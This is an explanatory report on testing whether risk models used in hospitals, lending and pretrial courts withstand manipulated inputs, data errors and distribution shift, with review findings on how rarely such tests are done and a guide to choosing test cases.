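# Testing whether models used in medicine, lending and criminal justice withstand manipulated and changing inputs

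## What it means for a model to withstand changes in its input

Hospitals, lenders and courts use statistical models to estimate the likelihood of events such as a patient developing a dangerous infection, a borrower falling behind or a defendant missing a court date. The model turns recorded facts about a person into a number, which the institution uses to help decide what happens to that person. Records are rarely perfect, because people mistype them, leave fields blank, measure the same thing with different equipment and sometimes lie. *Robustness* is the usual word for a model's ability to keep working properly when its inputs change. The word covers several properties, and a tester who confuses them will run the wrong test.

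### From a record to a decision

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its second version scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a set level, staff receive an alert, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. That level is the *decision threshold*, the score at which a model's output changes from one decision to another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the model through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it.

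A credit model has much the same parts. It estimates the chance that an applicant will default from their income, debts and repayment history. The lender refuses applicants whose estimated chance of default is above a cut-off, and may ask a loan officer to review those close to it.

The best-documented case in American courts is the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment tool for the period between arrest and trial. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), lists the tool's nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, four facts about earlier convictions and sentences, and two about missed court dates. From these the tool computes a score of 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*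 adds that the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation, and the judge makes the final decision.

Judges can and do depart from a tool's recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four Utah counties that randomly assigned defendants to judges' decisions made with or without the tool's output. Where judges had the output, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases and released the defendant against the opposite recommendation in another 5.6%, so they disagreed with the tool in just over half the cases. An altered input can therefore change the recommendation without changing the outcome, and a tester has to decide which of the two to measure.

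*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for letting a person override a rule when the data contain errors or the case is unusual, but a person can correct an error only if they are able to notice it. The Utah judges ruled on paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the results of any online history search they chose to run. If the same wrong entry is in both the court database and the tool's inputs, the judge may have nothing to check it against. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, found high rates of override and little evidence on when overriding makes decisions better or worse.

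The threshold determines which changes in a score matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat setting it as a normative choice, because lowering it catches more people who will reoffend but also flags more who would not. If a 35% risk of reoffending counts as high, an error that moves a score from 34% to 36% changes the decision, but a much larger error, from 5% to 25%, does not.

### One loan application, three kinds of change

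A hypothetical loan applicant earns 2,400 a month. The model estimates an 11% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%.

Suppose the applicant types 3,000 in the income field instead. The estimate falls to 7% and the loan is approved. This is *input manipulation*, which means deliberately changing a model's input to get a different output.

A second applicant really does earn 3,000, which would give a model estimate of 7%. But the recorded income may differ because a clerk drops a zero, because one branch records pay before tax and another after tax, or because the field is left blank and the software fills in an average. Such unintended changes are called *input fluctuation*, and they can still move the estimate across the decision threshold.

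A third applicant also earns 3,000, the record contains no errors, and the model again returns 7%. But the lender built the model on loans from years when jobs were plentiful, and people with these figures now default 12% of the time. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is used on.

The three kinds of change require different tests. For fluctuation, a tester can take a real record, make a controlled change to it (a *perturbation*), run the model again and compare the results. The same procedure works for manipulation, but the tester must first write a *threat model*, which describes who might alter the input and what changes they could make without being caught. Neither test would detect the third kind of change. Testing for that requires fresh data with known outcomes, or at least a way to reweight the existing data.

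Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give distribution shift an exact form. Divide the variables into a group $Z$ whose distribution stays fixed, a group $W$ whose distribution may move, and the remainder $V$. The joint distribution factors into

$$P(V \mid W, Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(Z),$$

and a shift replaces the middle term with some other $Q(W \mid Z)$ while the outer two stay put. In their hospital example $Z$ holds the patient facts that doctors use in deciding on a blood test, and $W$ is whether the doctor orders it. The patients stay the same and only the ordering habits differ, but a model that depends heavily on that test could become unsafe in a hospital that seldom runs it. For the third loan applicant, $Z$ is the application form and $W$ is default. The method has a limit which its inventors state plainly: a dataset can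 only speak to variation it already contains, so emergency department records cannot show how a model will do in intensive care.

Much of the literature uses two categories where this section uses three. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, and puts both sensor noise and drift over time in the latter. It also notes that an attacker can cause a distribution shift. In lending, this can happen without coordination. If word spreads that nobody checks the income field, other applicants copy one applicant's lie and the whole population of applications changes. The categories therefore overlap, but noise and shift are worth separating because models fail differently under each. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) describes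 a melanoma system that reacted to surgeons' pen marks on the skin, and a pneumonia detector that did poorly on chest X-rays from hospitals other than its own. A tester could reproduce the pen marks on an existing photograph, but would need images from other hospitals to test for the second problem.

### Robust in what respect, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) review existing definitions of robustness. One technical standard describes it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no one can guarantee for any system. The common intuition that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output doesn't specify what counts as small or which output matters. Tamponi and colleagues prefer to ask "robustness *of what*?" and "robustness *to what*?"

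They draw here on a philosophical analysis by Freiesleben and Grote, for whom robustness is the relative stability of a chosen target under specified changes to something else, the modifier. Two more things have to be fixed before the definition can do any work: the range of changes under consideration, and how far the target may move before it counts as unstable. Write $T$ for the target, $T_m$ for the same target after change $m$, and $\alpha$ for the tolerance. The target is robust if

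$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha$$

for every $m$ in the range, where $d$ is some measure of distance. Leave any of these unstated and the claim "this model is robust" cannot be checked, because there is no observation that would count against it.

The sepsis model shows how much depends on the target. The most common measure of a model like this is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Across the four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Now take a different target, the threshold a hospital needs if it wants to catch 60% of sepsis cases. That ran from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its threshold from a colleague elsewhere could miss far more patients than it intended,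 even though the AUROC looked respectable at both places. (Each site had tuned the model on its own records beforehand, so this is not a clean test of one fixed model. It is how hospitals actually use it, though.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every patient's score rises by ten points, the AUROC stays the same, but many patients can cross the decision threshold. Testing whether decisions are stable therefore requires counting the decisions that change, for instance with the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes when a tester perturbs the input.

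*External validation*, the usual check for distribution shift, tests a model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the standard example of why this check matters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital would have been a poor guide to the model's performance at another.

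The modifier matters as much as the target. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, had to make rule-based decisions on requests that included an emotional story. Their decisions changed by only 0.3% in the financial cases and 0.8% in the medical ones, neither distinguishable from zero, and stronger emotion had no stronger effect. The paper suggests that robustness is a general property of models trained in this way. That reading is too broad, because the result concerns only emotional storytelling. Other modifiers, such as a mistyped blood value, need their own tests.

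### When the answer ought to change

A good model's output should change when a relevant fact about the applicant changes. The first loan applicant raised the income field from 2,400 to 3,000 without earning more. If the applicant had really got a pay rise, the estimate should have fallen. The model receives the same input in both cases, so whether its estimate should change depends on a fact outside the record. A lender cannot solve the problem of inflated income claims by making its model ignore income, since that would discard one of the better reasons for granting a loan. It has to check payslips or find another input that is harder to fake.

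Testers therefore look for *label-preserving changes*, which should leave the correct answer the same. For example, a form could give the same salary per year instead of per month, as long as it states the period. Lowering a patient's recorded blood pressure to a dangerous level doesn't qualify, because the correct answer could change too.

The best-known tests of this kind use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs found by searching for changes, usually small ones, that make a model err. They became widely known through research on image recognition in 2013 and 2014, in which slight changes to a picture made a system misclassify it. Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of data.

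Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the method by searching for changes that alter the true answer but not the model's output. They altered images of handwritten digits to look like different digits, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and asked 40 people what they saw. People read a new digit in 55% of the images when the limit was on how many pixels could change, and in 21% when it was on how much each pixel's value could change. On those successful images, models trained to withstand small changes agreed with the human reading less than 58% of the time under the first limit and less than 5% under the second, and did worse than models without such training. A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), also concluded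 that training a model too strongly for stability makes it stop responding to changes that matter.

Jacobsen and colleagues note that a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. Such a model can still have high accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Its flip rate is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it cannot rank anyone above anyone else. A stability figure therefore has to come with a measure of accuracy, preferably one on which a constant model cannot score well.

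Models can respond too little when a patient's readings become dangerous. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict death in hospital raised their estimates when one or more vital signs in intensive-care records were changed from healthy to dangerous values. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases. One neural network raised its risk estimate only to between 0.01 and 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C, although its alarm threshold was 0.22.

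One could fairly object that a patient whose temperature stays that low for two days while every other reading remains normal is unusual, and that doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 test cases, with the other labels inferred from published ranges. The results on the Glasgow Coma Scale are harder to dismiss. A lower total on that scale means a worse injury, yet the same network gave a patient with a total of 10 a 0.01 risk of dying and a patient with a total of 12 a risk of 0.58. This model could easily have passed a test that only added a little noise to healthy patients' temperatures.

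## How often robustness is tested, and why so rarely

Nobody keeps a register of robustness tests. The best substitute is a handful of reviews that count what researchers report in published papers. Most cover medicine, and they count different things, so averaging their percentages would be a mistake.

### Counts from medicine

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of medical data and usable for many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence, present for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Only 9.8% had results from external sites, 5.9% from shifted data and 3.9% from synthetic data. The shares overlap because some models had more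 than one test. The percentages all fit a total of 51 models, so 5.9% probably means three.

Xian and colleagues regard consistency across datasets as a convenient proxy for robustness, but not a guarantee of it, because how the datasets are related is generally unknown. For example, if two collections of chest X-rays come from similar scanners and patients, a model could do equally well on both and still fail at another hospital.

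Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, wanted to know what researchers mean by the word. From 8,585 search results they kept 274 records that described some notion of robustness, and sorted these notions into eight concepts:

- input perturbations and alterations, such as noise or blur
- missing data
- label noise, meaning wrong or uncertain answers in the training data
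- imbalanced data, where one outcome is rare
- feature selection and extraction
- model specification and learning
- external data and domain shift
- adversarial attacks

Several of these concepts concern how developers build a model more than the conditions in which it is used. Counting each combination of specialty, data type, model type and concept separately gave a total of 526. Input perturbation was the most frequent concept, appearing in 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data was the least frequent, appearing in 15 (3%).

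The review included only records that discussed robustness, so the 27% describes what such papers discuss and does not measure the share of medical models that anyone has tested. The review's counts contradict *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which cites the review for the statement that stability under input perturbation is among the least tested notions.

Adversarial attacks appeared only in work on deep learning, where they made up 15% of the combinations. Regression models and other methods outside deep learning, such as decision trees, accounted for more than a third of the combinations. Balendran and colleagues attribute the pattern to the aim of these attacks, which is to change the output while leaving the input looking the same to a person. That makes more sense for a scan or a heart trace than for a row of laboratory values. Only one study attacked written clinical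 notes. Their literature search ended in March 2023, so it misses nearly all the work on foundation models.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. The review's data form had fields for how much performance dropped under added noise, lower resolution and domain shift. All three fields were blank for all 213 studies.

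That result is slightly less bleak than it looks, because Brak and colleagues acknowledge that their form may have missed informal checks. They describe one study that came very close to a robustness test. Its model outlined tumours using several types of MRI image, and when one type was missing, its Dice score fell from 0.901 to 0.688. The Dice score measures overlap with an expert's outline, and 1 is a perfect match. A missing image is clearly an altered input, but the form had no field for it. It is therefore safe to conclude only that no study reported a loss of performance in the form the reviewers were looking for.

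External validation is more common but still unusual. Brak and colleagues found it in 40 of the 213 studies (18.8%), and most of those 40 used another public benchmark, which could be a different year's edition of the one used for training. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) counted only validation on data from a different setting, and found it in under 4% of studies in leading medical informatics journals over 13 years. The two figures may differ as much because of definitions and choice of journals as because of any real difference in practice.

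### What exists for lending and criminal justice

There appears to be no comparable count for lending or criminal justice. The medical percentages can't substitute for one, because lenders and courts have different data, supervisors and reasons to test.

For lending, the closest evidence on how often robustness is tested is *Credit Scoring Methods* (2021), a review of 110 journal articles published between 2016 and mid-2021. It reports that 86.5% relied on a holdout sample or cross-validation. Both methods set aside part of the data for testing, usually from the same pool as the training cases. The review names five articles that instead tested a model on a later period, which is the simplest check for distribution shift. It does not count studies that altered the inputs.

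Some studies do test credit models against altered inputs. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, added missing values, noise, outliers and wrong labels to an open dataset and measured the effect on ten kinds of model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) describes attacks that change only the fields a loan applicant could alter. These papers show that such tests are feasible, but not how common they are. One of the largest recent comparisons suggests that they remain outside the mainstream. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, ran 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Their research questions covered accuracy, small samples and rare defaults, but not altered or mistaken inputs.

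Published attacks on tabular models are also hard to compare. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 studies from all fields, which used 61 datasets in total. Of those datasets, 32 appeared in only one study each, and one still in use dates from 1936.

In criminal justice, CSG Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2020) summarises a search for US evaluations of risk assessment tools from 1970 to 2012. The search found 53 studies, and for most tools only one or two had checked whether the scores predicted reoffending. That evidence is old, and the Public Safety Assessment alone has since had validation studies in Kentucky, California, Texas and New Mexico.

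A more informative count is how many studies evaluate interrater reliability, the extent to which two assessors who score the same person reach the same result. When assessors have to interpret a file or an interview, measuring it tests the effect of changing inputs, because the person stays the same and only the recorded answers differ. Very few studies have evaluated it, according to a brief from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, and the review of work up to 2012 put the share below 4%.

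### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Robustness tests are rare partly because some require data on what eventually happened to each person. Baesens and colleagues define the probability of default over a fixed horizon, so a lender that sets the horizon at a year must wait a year before it can score its predictions. For Catalonia's prison risk tool, the wait is five years. By then, the population may have changed again, or the agency may have replaced the tool.

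Other outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases the defendant. This is called the *selective labels* problem. Outcomes are known only for people whom earlier decisions approved or released, and those people are unlikely to resemble the rest.

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, ran into this when they tested the Public Safety Assessment in New Mexico. Their rules excluded defendants who stayed in custody throughout the case, and those who were free for less than three days before it closed. They had little choice, since someone in jail has no chance to miss a court date. (Oddly, their own table marks only 83.4% of the final sample as released before trial, so they may not have applied the rule throughout.)

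Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 160 of them before trial, a rate of 20%. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 would have been rearrested if released, so the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 16%, if none would have been, to 36%, if all would have been. More data on released defendants would not narrow that range. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Estimating whether those applicants would have repaid is called *reject inference*, and it relies on assumptions that the lender's own repayment records can't confirm.

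Late and missing outcomes explain only part of the shortage of robustness tests. A tester needs outcomes to measure accuracy and to detect most kinds of distribution shift, but not to count how many decisions change when inputs are edited. For example, a tester can remove a missed court date that a clerk entered twice and see whether the model's recommendation changes. As long as the edit doesn't change the correct answer, the tester doesn't have to wait to find out whether the defendant reoffends.

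### Records and models that testers cannot use

Severson and colleagues also show how poor records limit a validation. They received 53,268 cases from six judicial districts but could use only 10,872, about a fifth, from two of the districts. Part of the loss came from ordinary requirements such as complete outcomes and enough time at liberty. Much of the rest came from problems with jail records. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and for 50–60% in some counties. Many of the surviving logs were handwritten or badly scanned, and software could not read them. Santa Fe County was missing less than 1% of its logs, but the researchers still found hundreds of cases there with wrong dates or incomplete entries.

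In the districts with usable records, the tool's AUROC was 0.713 for court appearance, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for new violence. Three-quarters of those cases came from a single district. The four districts without usable records use the same tool, but this study doesn't show how well it works there. Its performance may not be similar, since a court system that keeps poor records may differ in other ways too.

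Even in the good records, the state's data on new criminal activity disagreed with the researchers' manual lookups 7.3% of the time. Such errors make the validation less accurate, and they can also affect later assessments. A new charge in today's data can become the "pending charge" in the same person's next assessment, which is one of the tool's nine inputs. Inputs may therefore fluctuate most where testing is hardest.

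In lending, good records often exist but outsiders can't see them. *PDx* (2025), a paper on forecasting defaults for digital lenders, notes that confidentiality agreements cover the private datasets in earlier studies, so other researchers can't reuse them. Researchers fall back on public data, including the popular German, Australian and Japanese credit datasets, which each hold 1,000 cases or fewer. The German data date from the 1970s and contain a higher share of bad loans than a real portfolio would. Even so, *Representation Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on auditing decisions about people, cites a survey in which they ranked third among the datasets used in research on algorithmic fairness.

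Small samples are a particular problem for robustness tests because the effects being measured can be small. If a typing error changes 10 decisions in 1,000, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The German data also has an unusual mix of loans, with 30% of borrowers defaulting. A lender with a 3% default rate will have a different share of applicants near its decision threshold, so the share of decisions that change in the German data is of very little use to it.

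Lack of public data is a weaker excuse than it used to be, though. *Credit Scoring Methods* lists a public set of 150,000 borrowers from a data science competition, along with far larger files from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club and the US mortgage company Fannie Mae. These files give researchers enough data to test how ordinary credit models respond to mistyped incomes, but they can't show how a particular lender's model behaves.

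Testing a model's robustness requires access to it. Xian and colleagues point out that tracing why a model fails becomes impractical when users can see only its outputs or know too little about its development. But outputs are enough to count changed decisions if the vendor lets a tester submit altered records. A hospital or bank that buys a model could require this in the contract. Secrecy doesn't prevent testing of the Public Safety Assessment, because its publisher makes the scoring rules public.

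### Little reward for finding a failure

Some tests are rare because they take a lot of specialists' time. Brak and colleagues note that an expert may need 20 to 60 minutes, or longer, to outline a tumour on one patient's set of MRI images. A hospital that wanted to check a model on 200 of its own patients would need roughly 67 to 200 hours of a specialist's time. A second specialist would double that time but would be hard to do without, because two experts' outlines of the same tumour often overlap by only 74–85%. If a model's Dice score drops from 0.90 to 0.85 at a new hospital, the model may be worse there, or the new expert may draw tumours differently.

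New scans are expensive to test on because an expert has to outline the tumour in each one. If a tester adds noise to a scan that has already been outlined, the outline is still correct, as long as the noise doesn't hide the tumour. The cost of experts therefore helps explain why so few of the 213 brain tumour studies used patients from other hospitals, but not why none was recorded as testing with added noise.

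Publication habits probably matter more here. *Credit Scoring Methods* describes a survivorship bias in its field, where new models that fail to beat the standard ones don't get published. The review offers this as a likely explanation and doesn't measure it, but it gives an example of where such pressure could lead, a 29-layer combination of models developed on 1,000 loans. Researchers under that pressure have good reason to improve their headline accuracy and no obvious reason to add an experiment that might make the model look fragile. Habits have improved in one respect, as the share of credit scoring papers that used two or more kinds of performance measure rose from 7.8% in 2012–2015 to 46.3% in the following period. But using more measures on a clean test set doesn't show how a model performs when its inputs are manipulated or change.

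The same habit affects products already in use. Bellibatlu and colleagues observe that hospitals' decision-support systems usually gain clearance on a single accuracy number from held-out data. Their main example is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which passed internal benchmarks. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023.

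The available guidance offers limited help to developers who want to do better. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI, with a search up to February 2026. Only 11.4% met their standard for validation suited to the intended use, which was to require independent external data and consider the design of the study that produced the data. Most of the 46 addressed research rather than clinical use.

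Ready-made software is scarce too. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared ten widely used tools and guidelines and found that only one, CheckList, which is for text, had a packaged, quantitative test of whether a model's output stays stable when the same facts are recorded differently. Their comparison promotes their own package, so it deserves some caution. Even without a package, a developer could write the basic test in a few lines of code.

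Vendors also have little incentive to test for robustness. A vendor that finds a failure has to repair the model, warn its customers or keep quiet about a known problem, while one that never tests can still show a respectable accuracy figure. Buyers could change this by asking for robustness results before they sign, and regulators could require them. Xian and colleagues judge that current rules on AI and health software lack the detail developers need to know which tests to run. Vendors can skip the tests with few consequences, at least until an outsider runs them, though this doesn't prove that they avoid testing on purpose.

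### Tests that nobody publishes

Lenders and vendors might say that they run these tests privately, which is partly true of banks. Baesens and colleagues note that regulators assess how well credit models separate good borrowers from bad ones and how accurate their probabilities are. Regulators also require validation, stability monitoring and *backtesting* (comparing predicted defaults with those that later occurred). A bank under such supervision almost certainly has private evidence about distribution shift. Counts of academic papers don't include this evidence, so they understate how much testing banks do.

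These checks test robustness only in part. If more applicants begin to overstate their income, backtesting will eventually show more defaults than the model predicted, but it won't show whether the cause was false incomes, a recession or a fault in the data feed. It also won't show in advance how much an applicant would have to overstate their income to turn a refusal into an approval. Some banks may well test that separately, but no survey appears to record how many do.

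Outside checks have sometimes found worse results than developers reported. In *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, Miller, Kimonis and colleagues measured how far professionals agreed when they used three tools to assess sex offenders in real cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tools scored 0.78, 0.74 and 0.60, all lower than their manuals reported. Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model were also higher than the pooled result from outside studies. These four products are a small and possibly unrepresentative group, since researchers may prefer to examine products they already doubt, but they are reason enough not to accept a private result on trust.

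An outsider can draw only a limited conclusion when a vendor publishes no robustness results. Suppose that, of 100 vendors, 40 have run no robustness test, 30 have run one and passed, and 30 have run one and failed. If half of those that passed publish the result and none of those that failed do, 85 vendors publish nothing: 40 that never tested, 15 that passed and 30 that failed. Of those 85, 47% never tested, up only slightly from 40% of all vendors, and 18% passed, down from 30%.

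The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If vendors never publish such results, good or bad, which may be close to the truth for banks, a buyer can learn nothing from the absence of a published result. Whenever vendors are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, that absence is weak evidence about whether a test took place and slightly better evidence about whether a good result exists. A hospital, lender or court choosing a model should treat the model's robustness as unknown and ask the vendor which inputs it altered, by how much, on how many cases, and how many decisions changed.

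## Deciding which changes to test

A loan form with 20 fields can go wrong in more ways than anyone could test, and a patient's message to a chatbot can go wrong in even more. Testers have to choose which changes to test, and a careless choice produces results that nobody can use. For example, a lender who finds that random noise flips 2% of a model's decisions learns almost nothing about what happens when applicants overstate their income. Testers can choose better by first working out how each input reaches the model and who handles it on the way.

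### Where each input comes from

The tester begins by listing every input, including those the user never sees. For a credit model, the list covers the typed fields, the credit bureau's file and any values the software fills in. For a medical chatbot, it covers the patient's message, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded photographs and any records the software retrieves.

Testers record who supplies each input and who could alter it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends recording this as carefully as security testers record network access and privileges. A member of the public may control a message or an uploaded file, an employee the workflow records, and a supplier a dataset or plug-in. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities an attacker might have. The two that matter most here are control over the data a deployed model receives,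 and the ability to submit queries and see the results. Attacks that require control of the training data or source code are better left to a security audit.

The threat model also needs a motive and a cost. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people attack a system only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a false income figure raises an applicant's chance of approval by 60 percentage points and the loan is worth 2,000 to them, so the expected gain is 1,200. If the lie costs 20 to prepare and has a 5% chance of being detected, in which case the applicant loses 5,000, its expected cost is 270. If payslip checks raise the chance of detection to 30%, the expected cost rises to 1,520, which exceeds the expected gain even though the model hasn't changed. Few applicants will do this arithmetic, but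 it helps testers decide which lies to test first.

Testers should also record what the person knows and how many attempts they get. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and found that academic threat models often assume attackers can do more than is realistic, such as submit more queries. A chatbot user may be able to rephrase a request 50 times without penalty, while a loan applicant may get only a few tries before the lender notices. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) recommends the more cautious assumption that as little as possible is secret, because an analysis that gives the attacker full knowledge yields a worst-case estimate. The Public Safety Assessment's scoring rules are public, so testers should assume the person knows them.

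Accidental errors need a separate list. The staff who enter and correct records will know most of them, and correction logs may show how often each one happens. A tester needs those frequencies to turn a flip rate into an estimate of how many people an error affects.

### What the output should do

For each change on the list, testers need to write down the expected response before running the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool for testing language models that is built around this idea. Two of its tests can be used even when the true outcomes are unknown. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer and expects the same output. In a *directional test*, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction and checks that it doesn't move the other way.

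One directional test added a negative phrase, such as "You are lame", to tweets about airlines. This should not have made the rated sentiment more positive, but Google's commercial service rated the tweets noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. In an invariance test, swapping two neighbouring letters changed 10.2% of the same service's ratings. Those results date from 2019, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes for large language models.

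Sometimes the right response is to refuse or to ask for more information. The General Pharmaceutical Council's *Providing weight management services FAQs* says that pharmacy prescribers in Great Britain who can't verify a person's weight or height should direct them to a care provider who can assess them properly. Most credit models return a number whatever they receive, so the software or staff around the model must do the refusing, and the test must cover the whole system.

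The table works through one input from each field.

| | Request for a weight-loss drug | Loan application | Pretrial risk form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "I have high blood pressure" | Monthly income | Whether the current charge is violent |
| Who supplies it | The patient | The applicant, sometimes through a broker | Police or prosecutors, through court staff |
| Who might alter it, and why | A patient who does not qualify but wants the drug | An applicant who wants approval, or a broker who wants a commission | An officer or prosecutor who wants the defendant held |
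| Cost and chance of detection | Almost no cost; little chance of detection unless someone asks for proof | Little cost for a typed figure, more for a forged payslip; detection likely if the lender contacts the employer | Little cost; a judge or defence lawyer may object, perhaps only after the first decision |
| Accidents | Misremembered diagnosis, typing error | Dropped zero, yearly pay in the monthly field | Wrong offence code, another person's record |
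| Output should stay the same if | The patient writes "hypertension" instead | The form gives the same pay per year and says so | Staff enter the same offence by statute number instead of name |
| Output should move in a known direction if | The patient adds a condition that makes the drug unsafe: approval becomes less likely | Real income falls: estimated risk does not fall | The charge changes from non-violent to violent: a flag for violence does not disappear |
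| System should stop and ask if | Nobody has verified the claim | Income is blank or contradicts the payslip | The charge is missing or contradicts the police report |

Some evidence supports the loan column. New Zealand Police's *FCPN Product* (2026) lists income, employment, assets, debts and the source of the deposit among the facts people misrepresent in mortgage fraud, often with the same third parties involved at several lenders. In the United States, Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk decreased in beginning of 2026* (2026) estimates that 1 in 129 mortgage applications showed signs of fraud in the first quarter. This figure is a rough guide at best, because Cotality sells data to the property industry and drew the figure from its own index. The motives in the pretrial column are assumptions that a tester would have to check locally.

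A false income doesn't fit neatly into any of the last three rows, because nothing in the figure an applicant enters shows that it is false. A tester can still measure how much an applicant would have to overstate their income to turn a refusal into an approval, and check whether the lender would catch an overstatement of that size.

### Xian's pharmacy chatbot

Xian and colleagues call the finished list a *robustness specification*. It sets out the priority scenarios that a model must withstand in a particular task. Each scenario specifies how the input might degrade and which measure of performance to protect. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where teams that can't run every test run the most important ones first.

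Their main example is a chatbot that advises patients on over-the-counter medicines and can generate a medication request. Some of the nine scenarios in its specification, such as paraphrases and typing errors in the instructions, should not change the answer. Others should, including drug combinations, drug interactions, dosage limits and the patient's history. For example, someone who mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, should get different advice about ibuprofen from someone who doesn't.

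Two scenarios involve refusals. The chatbot must refuse requests for prescription drugs, and it may refuse to continue if a patient won't supply enough information. The specification doesn't define the correct response for the remaining four scenarios: conversations of up to 12 turns; specialised vocabulary, including manufacturers' products; stock availability and provider preference; and requests that are off-topic or name non-existent drugs.

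Xian and colleagues intend each line of their example list to become a few quantitative tests. For typing errors, a tester might misspell the drug name in each of 300 patient questions and count how often the recommended medicine or dose changes. The example gives no number of cases and no maximum error rate, so two vendors could both claim to meet it after very different amounts of testing. It also contains no scenario in which the patient lies. The list should include one, because a person who wants more of a medicine than is safe has a reason to say they have taken none today.

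### Realistic changes and small distances

Another way to choose test cases is to set a mathematical limit on the size of a change and search every change within it. For text, the usual measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" takes one edit. Changing "hypertension" to "hypotension" takes two, though the words have opposite meanings, while changing "hypertension" to "high blood pressure" takes at least seven and keeps the meaning the same.

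For images, testers often use *Euclidean distance*. They subtract each pixel's old value from its new one, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

In a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by one level produces an image at a Euclidean distance of 1,000 from the original, and nobody would see the change. Brightening a four-by-four block by 250 levels gives the same distance, but it puts a white dot on the scan that a radiologist might take for a calcium deposit.

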